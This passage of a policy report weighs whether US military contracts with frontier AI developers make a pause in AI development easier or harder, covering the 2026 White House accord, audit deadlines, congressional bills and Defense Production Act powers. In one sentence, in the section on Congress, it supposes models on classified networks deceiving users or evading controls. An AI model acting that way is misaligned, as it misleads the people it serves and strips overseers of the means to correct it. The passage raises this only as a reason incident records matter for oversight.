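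Officials may also have left the military argument unsaid because they took it for granted. Trump had made American dominance in AI a national security goal in 2025, and an adviser who accepted it would not need to repeat it when rejecting a slowdown. The public replies therefore provide no evidence that defense ties mattered, but they do not rule out that they did.

### The White House accord and the December deadlines

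President Trump responded on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Four of the six companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

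None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train its next model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). His praise was consistent with his speech in Paris in February 2025, before any of the frontier AI contracts.

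The government added deadlines in December. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. Even so, an auditor's report of poor controls would give officials grounds to act, and a later law could make the same audits a condition for training.

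Trump's position on China is less clear. He has refused to work with China on AI safety, but Amodei credits the White House with taking steps in September, the month of a Chinese state visit, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident like OpenAI's in July, but neither could use it to verify whether the other had stopped training a more capable model.

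A small agreement of this kind can still precede a larger one. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their own hotline. Less than two months later, after years of negotiating about nuclear tests, they signed the treaty banning most of them. No comparable talks between Washington and Beijing about the pace of AI are publicly known.

### What Congress has considered

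VandeHei and Allen wrote on December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, that the call had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement". This was predictable by September, when Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) reported that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year and described Trump's approach to AI as "all gas, no brakes". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

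The congressional proposals that deal directly with military AI are about its use. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization act would put the review of autonomous weapons and parts of the human judgment rule into law. It would also require records of incidents and bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, a limit missing from the published text of Trump's June memorandum. The draft also urges the Pentagon to use AI more.

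A separate Senate bill from October concerns oversight of frontier models in military use. Neither measure had become law by early December. The defense act is more likely to pass because Congress has passed one every year since 1961, though the House and Senate often drop individual provisions when they agree on a final text. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

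A developer could train a model a hundred times larger than any existing one without breaking any of the limits in the defense draft. The incident records might still inform a later decision about the pace of AI development. If models on classified networks began to deceive their users or evade controls, Congress would be more likely to find out, provided it could see the records.

Democrats take control of both houses in January, which may make a law on development itself more likely. The law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

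### The case that military ties make a pause easier

The failure of the 2026 proposals does not show that military ties are an obstacle to slowing AI development. Those ties could even help a future president who wanted a pause, because they give the government knowledge and powers it would otherwise lack.

The first advantage is expertise. Ten years ago few officials had experience with language models. Now intelligence analysts, programmers and military testers use them every day, and the 2025 contracts require developers to brief the Pentagon on their future models. Officials who have seen a model make serious mistakes can better judge a developer's claim that the next one is safe. They may also be more willing to believe a warning from their own staff than one from a nonprofit that has opposed the technology for years.

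An executive order of June 2 also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which gives the government early, priority access to some models. The government has kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations urged Trump to publish it and develop it openly. Secret reviews could give a president early warning of a dangerous model, but the public would have little way of knowing whether the president had ignored the warning.

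Secure facilities would also help during a pause. The most advanced existing models would be valuable targets for spies, since a rival that stole one could catch up while American developers stood still. The armed forces and intelligence agencies know more than most companies about guarding secrets from a foreign state. They can also provide places for researchers to study a dangerous model without connecting it to the internet.

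The government's legal powers are less certain. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act to move data center capacity away from training, but Congress wrote the law mainly to increase production, and a court could well reject its use to stop a product.

Section 708 of the same law looks more useful. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between competitors that help national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement by AI developers to wait 90 days between model generations might qualify if the president found a threat to national defense and the attorney general found that nothing less harmful to competition would work. This could solve the legal problem Amodei raised in September, and it depends on treating AI as a security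 issue.

Military support could also make a pause politically safer. Senators would probably listen more closely to a general than to an AI researcher on whether a halt was compatible with the country's defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 test ban, although they demanded continued underground testing in return. Defense and intelligence agencies would also have to help verify an agreement with China, for example by using satellites to watch for new data centers.

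Much of this case does not depend on military use of AI. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic come from outside the armed forces and can examine how the company trains its models, while a military customer mostly sees finished ones. The Commerce Department's testing center also has agreements with developers, and the government could build expertise there without making its commanders dependent on the developers' products. Military ties help most with protecting secrets and watching foreign rivals, and least with learning what a company is training.

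The administration also describes its access mainly as a military advantage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the agreements with eight companies put advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". The same access could support oversight, but somebody would have to assign officials to do it.

### Whether the government has used any of these powers

The table shows the closest known use of each power.

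| Power | How it could help a pause | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Reveal dangers before release | Voluntary reviews since June 2026, on confidential terms |
| Reporting under the Defense Production Act | Reveal large training runs | Biden required reports in 2023, and Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Voluntary agreements under section 708 | Protect companies that slow down together | Medical supplies in 2020, with no known use for AI |
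| Orders to suspend a model | Keep a dangerous model from users | An order to Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 |
| Contact with China | Help each side trust that the other has stopped | Steps toward a hotline for AI incidents |

None of these attempts stopped a company from training a more capable model. The order to Anthropic came closest, and it shows that the government can withdraw a model from users very quickly. But it applied to existing models, and Anthropic could still develop new ones. The companies themselves decided on the two halts in training that became public in 2026, OpenAI's after the July breach and Anthropic's delay until January.

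To use these powers for a pause, the government would first need reliable information about training runs in progress, which briefings from suppliers may not provide. It would probably also need a new law, because section 708 covers only companies that agree to take part, and if one large developer refused, the others might be unwilling to continue. Defense officials would also have to believe either that China would stop too or that the American lead was large enough to give up some months of it.

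Above all, the president would have to believe that continuing development is more dangerous than delaying it. Eisenhower reached a similar judgment about nuclear testing, over the objections of the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories. Trump has not reached that judgment about AI, even though the heads of the military's main AI suppliers have asked for a slower pace.
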